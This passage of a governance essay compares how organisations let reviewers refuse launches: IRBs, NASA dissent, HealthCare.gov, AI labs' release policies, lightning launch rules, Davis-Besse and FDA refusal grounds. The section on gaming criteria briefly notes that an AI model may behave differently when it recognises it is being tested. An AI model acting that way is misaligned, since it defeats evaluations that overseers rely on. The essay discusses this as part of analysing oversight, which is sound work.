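In all of these studies, the person who faces the rule also makes the decision, and nobody above them wants to go ahead. In the launch example, the experiments test whether a rule keeps someone's view of the risk close to the truth. They provide no evidence about C, because no one had the power to override the decision. Boulding and colleagues' new decision makers come closest to independent reviewers, but they had the final say. In an organisation, the executive who started the programme is often still there, one level up, when the independent reviewer reports.

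The results therefore apply more directly to the decision owner than to the reviewer, because the owner has a plan to defend and the power to continue it. If she accepts a criterion early, she is roughly in the position of the executives who committed themselves to a stopping rule. Their behaviour gives some reason to expect her to respect the criterion, especially if somebody else set the limit. There is less reason to expect this after a near miss, and none of the participants faced pressure from a customer.

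Researchers could test this directly by pairing a reviewer with a superior who earns a bonus for launching on time, and giving both the same evidence. Half of the pairs would agree on refusal criteria before seeing the evidence, and the other half would rely on the reviewer's judgement. The main result would be the share of refusals still standing at the deadline, counted separately for dangerous and safe launches so that stubbornness would not count as success. Following Lohmann, the researchers would have to count a refusal that the reviewer withdrew the same as one that the superior overrode. They should also vary whether anyone outside the pair would hear about an override, since the theory predicts that a superior will lose little by breaking a criterion if nobody else finds out.

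## Deciding who may refuse and who may reverse a refusal

How hard it is to override a reviewer depends largely on rules that an organisation writes long before any particular launch. These rules settle who may reverse a refusal and what that person has to do first. Four arrangements are common. Under a *binding veto*, nobody in the organisation can launch against the refusal. A *veto with appeal* lets one named body reverse it. With *recorded dissent*, the decision owner may go ahead, but only over a written objection. With *plain advice*, she may go ahead without answering the objection.

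| Arrangement | Who can reverse the reviewer | What reversal costs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding veto | Nobody in the organisation | The project must change its plans or find another reviewer | US institutional review boards |
| Veto with appeal | A second body that does not run the project | A second review, which takes time and may fail | UK research ethics committees |
| Recorded dissent | The decision owner or her superior | Signing against named objectors, sometimes in public | NASA's technical authorities |
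| Plain advice | The decision owner or her superior | Little, unless outsiders find out | HealthCare.gov |

### A veto that nobody can reverse

In the United States, a committee called an institutional review board must approve most federally funded research on people before it starts. Under federal regulations (45 CFR 46.109), the board can approve a study, require changes or refuse it. A board that refuses must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond, but the response goes to the same board.

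Under Section 46.111, the board can approve a study only if it finds, among other things, that risks are as low as sound design allows, that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and knowledge, that subjects are chosen fairly, and that they give informed consent. The researcher therefore has the burden of proof, and the board must refuse if evidence for any applicable condition is missing. Thiokol's engineers faced the opposite rule the night before Challenger flew, when they were expected to prove that the launch was unsafe.

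Section 46.112 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Review by Institution*, lets officials of a university or hospital stop a study that the board has approved, but bars them from approving one that it hasn't. *Review by institution*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, sets out an almost identical Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule for trials of drugs and devices. A dean who wants a grant can therefore argue with the board, but she cannot authorize the study herself.

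Even after approving a study, a board can suspend or end it under Section 46.113 if it breaks the board's requirements or causes unexpected serious harm. The board must promptly report its reasons to the researcher, the institution's officials and the head of the federal agency. The Justice Department's version of the rules, also in the eCFR, requires institutions to have written procedures for these reports. At NASA in 1986, by contrast, news of the O-ring dispute never got higher than two levels below the man who could order the launch.

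### Loose criteria and weak boards

This veto is about as strong as a veto can be, but its criteria are vague. "Reasonable" is a standard in Kaplow's sense, and boards apply it very differently. Shah, Whittle, Wilfond and colleagues (2004), in *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards for Pediatric Research?*, asked 188 board chairs to classify procedures on children using the regulations' risk categories. For allergy skin testing, 23% chose minimal risk, 43% a minor increase over minimal risk, and 27% more than a minor increase. The category matters because the regulations restrict research on children more tightly as the risk rises.

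Boards also disagree about whole studies. *Impact of IRB Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery, Kowalski and colleagues, 2006) describes one observational study that was submitted to 43 Veterans Affairs sites. One site exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 sent it to the full board, and one refused it as too risky. Approvals took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. Most of that delay probably didn't protect anyone, because the study only observed care.

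Those boards may have been too strict, but a board can also be too lax. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, made up a medical device company and a gel for surgeons to pour into the abdomen after an operation, then sent a plan for a trial to three real boards. Two turned it down, and their members called it "awful" and "a piece of junk", according to ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials*. The third, Coast IRB in Colorado, thought the gel "probably pretty safe" and approved the trial unanimously. GAO's *Human Subjects Research* (2009) concluded that the review system was "vulnerable to unethical manipulation".

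GAO also made up a review board, and the Department of Health and Human Services accepted its application. Coast said afterwards that it had trusted "the professional credentials of the distinguished men and women" on its board. Coast closed within months, Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* reported. Three boards are too few to estimate how often this happens. But all three had the same legal power and written criteria, so the difference between them lay in how carefully they read the plan. More than a decade earlier, GAO's *Protecting Human Research Subjects* had warned that pressure on time and resources was weakening review boards' oversight.

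The test also exposed a way round the veto. Section 46.112 requires approval by "an IRB", and a company that one commercial board has refused can often try another. Suppose each board has a 20% chance of passing a dangerous study. A company that tries two boards then has a 36% chance of approval (1 − 0.8²), and one that tries three has a 49% chance. In 2002 the FDA considered making companies tell each new board about earlier reviews, but it dropped the idea in 2006. An organisation that hires outside reviewers can prevent this more easily, by making the refusal apply to the launch itself and giving any later reviewer the earlier one's reasons.

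### A veto with one appeal

Researchers in the United Kingdom who receive an unfavourable opinion from a research ethics committee may appeal, and a different committee then considers the same application. This helps when one stubborn board refuses a good study, a problem that the American rules leave open. If each committee wrongly refuses 10% of good studies and their errors are independent, both committees would refuse only 1% of them.

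Like shopping around, an appeal gives a bad study another chance to pass. If each committee passes 20% of bad studies, an appeal raises that to 36%. The real figure is probably lower, because the second committee knows that the first one refused and there is only one further attempt. Appeals therefore suit launches where a wrong refusal does serious harm, such as delaying a treatment, more than launches where a wrong approval could kill many people.

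Who hears an appeal matters more than whether one exists. A second ethics committee gains nothing from the study it reviews, whereas an appeal to the executive who promised the launch date amounts to an override. Near a deadline, the time an appeal takes also favours the reviewer, since a hearing on Friday does little for a project that needs to launch on Tuesday. Managers will therefore ask for a faster procedure, and if they get one, the second body may have to decide overnight on evidence that the first reviewer had weeks to study.

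### Recorded dissent at NASA

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in February 2003, after foam from the external fuel tank damaged a wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver. Headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The aim was to have people who would not suffer from a delay judge whether it was necessary.

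NASA's later rules for managing projects keep two chains of command. Programme managers are responsible for cost and schedule, while technical authorities for engineering, safety and health are responsible for standards. Disputes between them go up both chains, with a final appeal to the office of the NASA Administrator. Someone who disagrees with a decision can accept and support it, or lodge a formal dissent that managers have to address. The rules also allow a programme manager to proceed "at risk" during an appeal if he tells the next level of technical authority. That works for ordering a part, which the agency can scrap later, but a launch can't be undone, so a launch procedure has to keep the vehicle on the ground until the appeal is over.

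The shuttle flight STS-121, in July 2006, tested this arrangement. Foam wedges called ice/frost ramps covered the brackets that held pipes and cables to the fuel tank, and engineers feared that pieces would break off and hit the orbiter. NASA's hazard analysis rated the danger "catastrophic" and "probable", which the shuttle programme defined as expected to happen at some time in the life of the programme. At the flight readiness review in June, Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, and Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, both voted no-go. They wanted NASA to redesign the ramps first.

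Michael Griffin, the Administrator, decided to launch. He doubted the rating because the shuttle had flown more than a hundred times with such ramps. He also argued that the foam threatened the orbiter more than the crew, because the astronauts could inspect the vehicle in orbit and wait on the space station for a rescue flight if they found serious damage. He was also worried about the schedule. The shuttles were due to retire in 2010, and he thought a long delay in 2006 would crowd the later flights and create worse pressure. O'Connor and Scolese kept their votes on the record but did not appeal. They agreed that the crew could take refuge on the station, so their objection concerned the loss of a vehicle. Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely.

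The safe landing is very weak evidence of who was right. If the rating meant, for instance, an even chance of losing an orbiter over 20 more flights, the risk on any one flight would be about 3.4%, so STS-121 would probably have landed safely even if the rating was correct. The two sides were also partly answering different questions, because the rating applied to a programme that kept flying with the ramps, while Griffin was deciding about one flight.

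Griffin had to explain in public why he was overruling his two most senior technical officers, and he said that he would move to end the shuttle programme if it lost another vehicle. Lohmann thought that this kind of audience made overrides harder. But recorded dissent mostly deters people who would be embarrassed to have their reasons read. Griffin was willing to defend his decision publicly, and a decision owner who is confident and has good arguments usually will be.

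It also depends on people being willing to dissent. In June 2024 two astronauts flew to the space station in Boeing's Starliner capsule, which developed helium leaks and lost several thrusters on the way. NASA brought the capsule back empty, and the crew came home on a SpaceX vehicle the following March. NASA's investigation of the flight, published in February 2026, criticised the agency's leadership and decision-making as well as the hardware. Staff told investigators that managers filtered out or dismissed views that did not fit the outcome they wanted, and that people had shouted in some meetings about the crew's return.

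The cautious side eventually won that argument. Still, the agency had had written rules for dissent for years by then, and some staff evidently felt that using them was not worth it. A low number of recorded dissents is therefore weak evidence that people agreed. An organisation can check by privately asking its reviewers after each launch whether they had wanted to object.

### Advice and a higher signature

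HealthCare.gov, the US government's website for buying health insurance, had to open on 1 October 2013. A federal computer system needs an "authority to operate", in which a senior official accepts the remaining security risk in writing. In September, Teresa Fryer, the chief information security officer at the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which ran the project, advised her superiors to deny that authority. Developers were still changing the site, and security testers had not been able to test the whole site as one working system.

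Fryer's advice did not stop the launch, and her memorandum recommending denial stayed a draft. Tony Trenkle, the agency's chief information officer, would normally have signed the authority to operate, but this time the document went to Marilyn Tavenner, the head of CMS. A memorandum to her on 27 September described the untested parts as a possible high risk, and she signed a six-month authority that day. Its conditions included a dedicated security team, regular scans and a full test within 60 to 90 days. Fryer, Trenkle and another official signed a page acknowledging that these measures did not reduce the risk of the system itself going into operation on 1 October.

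So the override required one signature from a more senior person. That made a named official responsible, which is better than nothing, and lawmakers later questioned CMS about it at length, but only after the site had opened. Missing test results also counted in the launch's favour, just as the lack of cold-weather data had for Challenger. An incomplete test would have prevented approval under the review boards' rules, but the CMS procedure treated it as a risk that somebody senior could accept.

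Fryer's worst fears did not come true. The site broke down on its first day because of faulty software and too little capacity, and no theft of personal data is known to have followed. After the full test in December, Fryer told a House committee that she was satisfied with the results. Tavenner may have judged the odds correctly, but when she made that judgement on 27 September, she had no test to base it on.

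An organisation that wants its reviewers only to advise can still make them harder to override. It could prevent the decision from passing to a new signatory after the usual one declines, or give it to someone who isn't responsible for the launch date, unlike Tavenner, who ran the agency that had to open the site on time.

### Decision rights at AI laboratories

AI laboratories publish policies on when they will release a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, lists internal and external oversight among the features these policies share. The policies differ mainly in who makes the final decision.

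OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns review to the Safety Advisory Group, senior staff from across the company. The group reads one report on what a new model can do and another on its safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. Its recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership" (the chief executive or someone he designates), who makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board of directors may reverse leadership's decision.

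The group's role is therefore advisory, except that it has the final say in doubtful cases on whether the framework covers a model. OpenAI documents the group's reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of its recommendation. The group also promises to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which works against blocking a launch.

The written criteria sound stricter than these decision rights make them. A model with what OpenAI calls High capability, such as one that can help a novice make a known biological weapon, "must have" safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, also rules out release while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. But leadership decides what is acceptable, and a refusal criterion binds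 the decision owner only if someone else decides whether it has been triggered. If the advisory group finds the safeguards insufficient and the chief executive finds them sufficient, the company can launch and say it has met the criterion.

That leaves the board as the real check. In an update for the 2025 Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said its Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until concerns are resolved. The committee belongs to the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and oversees safety throughout OpenAI, including the for-profit company. For the European Union, the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversee the risk. A board can be a strong reviewer because the chief executive can't overrule it, but it has to know there is something to review.

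OpenAI went further for training than for release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of September 2026, proposes written safety arguments for the company's largest reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. Someone other than the argument's author looks for holes in it and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run.

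This gives the head of safety a power over training that the advisory group lacks over release. Three people are also harder to wear down than one, though all three work for the same chief executive and two of them lead research. OpenAI said it was still putting the guidelines into practice. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had already announced that the company would revise the Preparedness Framework, so the rules for release may change too.

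*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework's original version, had proposed a similar rule that would have required four groups to sign off on any risky deployment and given each an emergency stop button. It argued that this rule would have prevented the Challenger launch, where it said engineers could advise but had no veto. That is too optimistic, because Thiokol's refusal did work as a veto until its executives withdrew it. Requiring four sign-offs would have helped only if at least one of the four groups had kept refusing.

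Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" receive the evidence and jointly decide whether the model may go ahead. The company informs its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of the directors and have no financial stake in Anthropic. The officer is more than an adviser as long as the chief executive treats the officer's agreement as necessary. In 2024, however, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who has a large stake in the company's success. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy around regular risk reports, with executive approval and external review, according to *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*.

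Google DeepMind relies on committees. Under its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, corporate governance bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council, approve the response when a model reaches a warning level. The same analysis describes a later sequence that runs from early-warning tests through mitigation to a step called risk acceptance. A committee is harder to pressure than one officer, but its members can also share the blame, so outsiders have no individual to hold responsible, whereas they could hold Griffin and Tavenner responsible. Google's management could also overrule the councils, as any company can overrule its committees.

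In all three companies, then, the people closest to the evidence can recommend or jointly approve a release, but nobody below the company's board can refuse one outright, as an ethics review board can refuse a study. The executives would probably answer that a binding veto could leave a company unable to correct a mistaken refusal while its competitors launch. The same objection applies to ethics review boards, and universities accept it, but they rarely lose a market because a study starts a year late.

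### Who employs the reviewer

A reviewer with a strong veto can still lose her job for using it. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group, and members serve for one year. Regular turnover brings in fresh views, as the framework notes, but it also lets leadership remove a difficult member without giving a reason, by waiting for her term to end. A longer fixed term would make removal harder, especially if the board made the appointments.

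Managers can also reorganise the team that supplies the evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, described a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Either way, the advisory group depends on staff who run the tests, and leadership controls their budget and managers. The Columbia board was addressing this problem when it asked for funding to come from headquarters rather than from the shuttle programme.

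Outside reviewers avoid some of these pressures but face others. In November 2026 OpenAI brought in assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. But outsiders see only what the company lets them see. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Commercial ethics boards have a different weakness because the companies they review pay their fees.

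Some laws protect reviewers directly. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, many organisations must have a data protection officer, who reports to the highest level of management. The organisation may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger, either to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. The Act does not give anyone the power to refuse a launch, and it may not protect a reviewer who votes no without reporting anything.

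When no rule protects reviewers who object, protection tends to come late. After Allan McDonald told the Rogers Commission about the teleconference, Thiokol moved him to a lesser job. The company restored him, and put him in charge of redesigning the joint, only after members of Congress had threatened its contracts. Few reviewers can count on Congress to step in for them, and most know this when they decide whether to object.

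Direct access to the board matters most when executives have already made up their minds. OpenAI's framework lets the board's safety committee demand reports from the leaders whose decisions it is supposed to check. If those leaders leave out an awkward objection, the committee may have no reason to ask for it, much as William Lucas at Marshall never learned how many engineers opposed the Challenger launch. The September 2026 guidelines do better, at least for training, because they give the committee access to the safety argument.

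A company could deal with most of these weaknesses in one short clause, written before it has a launch to argue about. For example:

The reviewer sends a refusal, with reasons, to the decision owner and the board's safety committee at the same time. The launch may not proceed unless the reviewer withdraws the refusal in writing or the committee reverses it by a recorded vote. If she withdraws it, she states what new evidence changed her mind. Nobody responsible for the launch date may decide her pay, promotion or reappointment.

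The sentence about withdrawal is there because of Thiokol, whose executives would have had to write down that they had hardly any new evidence.

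## Writing the grounds for refusal

Even when a reviewer's refusal is hard to reverse, she needs grounds that other people will recognise. Safety policies often contain only a phrase such as "significant unresolved safety concerns". Managers readily sign such wording because, on the eve of a launch, they can say that the concern isn't significant or that last week's analysis resolved it. Thiokol's engineers plainly had a significant unresolved concern about cold O-rings, and Kilminster even called the cold a concern when he read out the recommendation to launch.

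### The parts of a criterion

A criterion that can stop a launch has to state the hazard, the trigger, the evidence required, who declares that the trigger has occurred, the consequence, and the conditions for lifting the refusal. The table shows the vague phrase rewritten in that form for the shuttle's booster joints, as somebody might have written it before the Challenger accident.

| Part | Rewritten clause | What it guards against |
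|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Hot gas escaping through a booster joint | A manager reading the limit as a rule about something else |
| Trigger | Erosion of any O-ring, or soot behind a primary ring, in a recovered booster | Argument about what counts as "significant" |
| Evidence required | An inspection report on every joint from the last flight; a missing report counts as damage | Gaps in the data working in favour of launch |
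| Who declares it | A propulsion reviewer outside the booster project, within two days of the report | The project grading its own hardware |
| Consequence | Nobody may start fuelling the next shuttle | The limit turning into a target |
| What lifts it | Tests at the coldest permitted launch temperature in which the corrected joint stays undamaged, listed in a signed statement | A withdrawal without new evidence |

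The trigger here is damage that a technician can see, so using it doesn't require knowing the temperature at which the rings fail, which nobody knew in 1985. Drafters who can't set the right threshold can often still name an observation that should make everybody stop and investigate.

The clause is so strict that it would have grounded the fleet almost from the start, because NASA first found an eroded ring after the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981. Managers would probably have refused to sign it, or asked for a version that tolerated shallow erosion. But they would have had to make that case in writing in 1981, with no crew waiting on the pad, whereas a vague phrase lets both sides put off the argument until the night before a launch.

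Drafters should state the hazard even when the trigger seems to cover it. McDonald and Mulloy disputed which parts the booster's range of 40°F to 90°F covered, and a stated purpose would probably have settled the question.

### The rocket that set off its own lightning

American launch sites have used detailed written criteria for lightning since the late 1980s. They adopted them after NASA lost Atlas-Centaur 67, an uncrewed rocket carrying a Navy communications satellite. The rocket took off from Cape Canaveral into cloud and rain on 26 March 1987. According to *The Atlas/Centaur lightning strike incident*, it triggered a flash to the ground about 48 seconds into the flight. The current sent a false signal into the guidance computer's wiring, and the rocket broke up. The rocket had cost $78 million and the satellite $83 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Four Lightning Bolts Linked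 to Electrical Failure on Rocket*.

A rocket and its exhaust form a long electrical conductor, which concentrates the electric field at its ends. A launch can therefore trigger lightning in a cloud that would not have produced any on its own, so watching for thunderstorms is not enough. Roeder and McNamara's *A Survey Of The Lightning Launch Commit Criteria* reviewed the rules for the Air Force's weather squadron at Cape Canaveral. Eleven of the twelve rules then in force dealt with triggered lightning.

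NASA had already had a warning in November 1969, when Apollo 12 triggered lightning in similar weather, though its crew recovered and went on to the Moon. The rule at the time banned flying into a thunderstorm. Photographs and telemetry later showed no thunderstorm in the rocket's path, so NASA could truthfully say that nobody had broken the rule.

The agency then added limits on ordinary cloud. One barred flight through middle-level cloud layers at least 6,000 feet deep that contained the freezing level. A similar limit seems to have still applied in 1987, but the countdown continued that afternoon even though the cloud was probably deep enough to violate it. A limit stated only in terms of depth and freezing is also easy to mistake for a precaution against ice on the vehicle.

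The National Academies' *Proposed Weather Factors Governing Launch Commit Criteria and Flight Rules* contains the new shuttle weather rules that NASA had drafted by 1988. The draft lowered the depth limit to 4,500 feet for cloud with any part between 0°C and −20°C. It defined terms such as "anvil" and "planned flight path" and gave a short rationale for the lightning rules. It made one person, the launch weather officer, responsible for having evidence that no constraint was violated. The National Academies panel that reviewed the shuttle's weather support thought earlier launches had escaped trouble partly by chance, and wrote that "good luck need not be a requisite for acceptable space flight weather".

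### The rules now

A panel of scientists who study atmospheric electricity has guided the rules since then. According to NASA, all launches from federal sites now use the same rules, and launch companies and safety staff asked the panel to write down its reasoning. The resulting document, NASA (2010), explains each rule, which makes a limit's purpose harder to misread.

The current standard, NASA (2023), contains 35 requirements. Under one, an operator "shall wait 30 minutes to launch after any type of lightning occurs" within ten nautical miles of the flight path. Another bars flight through a cloud layer that is "greater than or equal to 1.4 km (4500 ft) thick" if any part of it is in the same temperature band as in 1988. The operator must also have "clear and convincing evidence that none of the criteria is violated". In law, "clear and convincing" is a standard of proof between "more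 likely than not" and "beyond reasonable doubt".

The 30-minute rule also has an exception, which operators can't use if they are missing the required data. The operator may launch sooner if the cloud that produced the lightning has moved more than ten nautical miles from the flight path, a working field mill (an instrument that measures the electric field at the ground) stands within five miles of each flash, and every relevant reading has stayed below 1,000 volts per metre for 15 minutes. If the field mill is broken, the operator has to wait the full half hour, which gives companies a reason to keep their instruments working.

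The U.S. Space Force tells its launch weather officers that they must be "clear and convinced" before giving a weather go. Melody Lovin, one of those officers, told Meteorological Technology International that the officers can stop a launch if it violates the weather criteria. An officer can therefore refuse by saying that she isn't convinced a listed condition is absent, without having to show that lightning is likely.

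No rocket launched in the United States has triggered or encountered lightning since Atlas-Centaur 67, according to the 2023 standard. The country had two known strikes in roughly the first 30 years of its space programme. At that rate, there would have been about 2.4 strikes in the next 36 years, and the chance of none would have been about 9% (e^−2.4). This ignores changes in the number of launches, but it suggests the rules probably helped. They also cause many delays. McNamara, Roeder and Merceret (2010) thought the rules might have become the leading weather reason for delayed and scrubbed launches at the Cape.

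Lightning is a favourable case for written criteria, though, because bad weather often clears within hours and the officer who decides doesn't work for the project. Thiokol's limit of 53°F, by contrast, might have kept the shuttle on the ground until April.

### Davis-Besse and the burden of proof

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faced a more expensive refusal in 2001. Control rods enter a reactor through nozzles in its steel lid, and inspectors at one plant had found cracks that could make a nozzle break off. In August the NRC asked operators to check for such cracks by 31 December, which meant shutting the reactor down. Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002) reported that only two plants had not done so by late autumn. One was Davis-Besse in Ohio, whose owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling stop at the end of March.

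NRC staff concluded that the plant was probably breaking safety regulations and drafted an order to shut it by the deadline, but the agency never issued it. *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, a critical account, quotes the staff's later judgement that "sufficient information is available to justify operation" until 16 February 2002, 47 days past the original date. After the plant shut down, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a pineapple in the reactor's lid. Only a thin stainless steel lining, not designed for the job, was holding in the reactor's pressure. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called it the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

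An NRC official told Ideastream that the December date had never been a regulatory requirement. In the table's terms, the request had a hazard and a deadline but no consequence, so a plant that missed the date kept running unless somebody senior decided to stop it.

GAO found that the NRC had no specific guidance for deciding whether to shut down a plant. Its staff borrowed guidance on changing operating licences, did not always follow it and mostly failed to record how they had applied it. They underestimated the risk, but even their estimate exceeded what the NRC normally accepted. Lochbaum (2013), a nuclear engineer and long-standing critic of the NRC, points out in *Cumulative Effects of Regulation?* that GAO had already criticised the lack of shutdown guidance in 1997.

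The NRC's inspector general reported in December 2002 that the agency appeared to have informally adopted an "unreasonably high burden" of absolute proof before it would close a plant. Its official standard instead required reasonable assurance that the public was safe before a plant could run. The inspector general also thought that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the decision. The commission's chairman, Richard Meserve, disputed the report. In its reply to GAO's draft, NRC (2004) complained that GAO had not given a balanced picture of the agency's actions and rejected the recommendation to write guidance on shutdowns. GAO stood by the recommendation.

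The NRC had a fair point that nobody can write a rule for every fault a reactor might develop, but the staff had known about these cracks for months and had set a date for checking them. The plant's licence forbade any leak through the reactor's pressure boundary, yet staff who had to prove a leak in the nozzles before ordering a shutdown could not do so until the plant was shut down.

A criterion could have avoided this circularity by making the missing inspection the trigger: a plant that has not inspected its nozzles by 31 December shuts down that day. The staff would then have needed to check only whether the inspection had been done on time. This matters most for activities that are already under way. If the regulator hesitates, a rocket stays on the pad, but a reactor keeps running, so the delay in effect approves its continued operation.

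### When the evidence is missing

Drafters can tell a reviewer to refuse if the evidence shows that a launch is unsafe, or to refuse unless it shows that the launch is safe. The two wordings lead to different decisions only when the evidence is unclear. Suppose 10 of 100 launches are dangerous, and tests correctly classify 60% of each group but are inconclusive for the rest. A reviewer who needs proof of danger lets four dangerous launches through. Requiring proof of safety stops those four as well, but also delays 36 safe launches until there are better tests. The stricter wording therefore delays nine safe launches for each additional dangerous one it stops, which is justified for a crewed rocket but probably not for a change to a website's colours.

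Those figures assume that projects test equally thoroughly under both wordings. If a reviewer needs proof of danger to block a launch, a team that expects bad news can skip the test. Kydland and Prescott's argument about builders on the flood plain applies here, because the reviewer's rule for missing evidence affects how much evidence she will get.

Microsoft's security *bug bar* is an example of refusing when a product is shown to be unsafe. Early in development, a team sets the severity at which a known security flaw will block release. A typical bar allows no known flaw graded "critical" or "important", and the company's guidance has told teams never to relax the bar once they have set it. The grades come with examples, such as a critical flaw that lets an anonymous attacker run code on a server over the network. This keeps arguments with managers short, because they can dispute only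 the grade. But the bar covers only known flaws, and a team that barely looks for flaws will find few, so Microsoft has paired it with compulsory testing and a final security review.

The American drug rules show how to write the stricter version. Under 21 CFR 314.125, the regulation that lists the Food and Drug Administration's grounds for refusing a new drug, an application can fail on safety in four ways:

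- The company did not run adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable.
- The results show that the drug is unsafe.
- The results do not show that the drug is safe.
- There is too little information to tell.

Only the second ground requires evidence of harm, so leaving a question unanswered doesn't help a company. There must also be substantial evidence that the drug works, and the FDA can refuse an application that contains an untrue statement of a material fact or comes from a company that won't let inspectors in. Ethics boards likewise cannot approve a study without evidence that it meets each required condition.

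The words "reasonably applicable" limit what the FDA can demand. Without such a limit, a reviewer could keep asking for one more study, and managers would have good reason to stop taking her refusals seriously. The regulation also applies its safety and effectiveness grounds more flexibly to certain drugs for life-threatening illnesses. A drafter can copy both features by naming the tests that would be enough and stating in advance which launches deserve a lower standard.

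Some industries put the burden on the project by making it write a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that the risk of putting a system to a particular use is low enough. OpenAI borrowed the idea in its September 2026 guidelines for training runs. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

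One weakness of a safety case as a ground for refusal is that the people who want to proceed write it. A reviewer who finds it unconvincing is back to defending her own judgement against a long, well-prepared document. A safety case works better with a few plain triggers attached, and the OpenAI guidelines contain two that the NRC could have used. As 卜 reports, a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, the company must start a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

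### Weighing everything together

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published the fullest argument against letting any single criterion decide a launch. *Safe to Deploy* (2025) explains that the company reviews its system before safety-relevant software updates, moves into new areas and changes of vehicle. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve criteria it uses. Some concern performance, such as how predicted collisions per million miles compare with a human benchmark, and whether the system meets minimum scores for avoiding crashes that other road users start. Others concern work that engineers must finish, such as dealing with every serious bug.

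Specialists responsible for each method propose targets before a review begins. A steering committee of senior leaders turns these into guidance, and a Safety Board approves them and later decides on the release. The targets are therefore set before anyone knows the results, much as in Uhlmann and Cohen's hiring experiment. But the board weighs all twelve criteria together, and Favarò and colleagues say that no criterion formally acts as a gate and that approval is more nuanced than a pass or a fail.

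It is reasonable to weigh safety measures together, because no single measure captures the safety of a car in city traffic, and a small miss on one may matter little if the others look good. Waymo can also approve part of a launch, which NASA couldn't do with the shuttle. The board can cap the fleet's mileage, exclude dense fog, or start in one city, and these limits reduce the exposure to harm while the company learns more.

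This arrangement, though, loses much of what makes a written criterion useful to a reviewer under pressure. If she objects that predicted collisions with cyclists missed their target, someone can reply that the other eleven criteria look fine and that the judgement is supposed to be holistic. Waymo says single events have blocked whole deployments, but outsiders can't tell how often a missed target led to a refusal because the paper leaves out the targets and the results. A company could keep the flexibility and still bind itself by letting two or three criteria block a launch on their own, such as any predicted increase in serious injuries, and weighing the rest.

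### Gaming the list

People who have to satisfy a list will look for the easiest way to do it. The lightning standard rules out several shortcuts. An operator may not turn off instruments "to create the appearance of meeting a requirement". If it isn't clear which of several rules applies to a cloud, the operator must apply them all. If radar, a rain gauge or an observer detects rain, the operator cannot use another method to cancel the finding. A company proposing a different rule must show clearly and convincingly that it is at least as safe as the one it would replace.

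Each of these provisions makes doubt count against launching, and drafters can adapt them for other fields. On a software team, two engineers may disagree a week before release about whether a flaw is "important" or "moderate". The team can agree beforehand that the higher grade stands until somebody outside the team lowers it. AI developers also have to deal with doubt about the test results themselves, because a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. According to 卜, OpenAI's guidelines call for tracking this behaviour during training. A good test result from a model that recognised the test is poor evidence, and a criterion should treat it as missing.

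### Hazards that nobody listed

Closing loopholes doesn't protect against hazards the drafters never thought of. Apollo 12 complied with its thunderstorm rule and still triggered lightning. Requiring an inspection gives some protection, because inspectors can find things they weren't looking for. The NRC's staff had worried about cracked nozzles at Davis-Besse, and the inspection for cracks led workers to the hole in the lid. But an inspection can reveal an unexpected hazard only if it is near the one being checked for.

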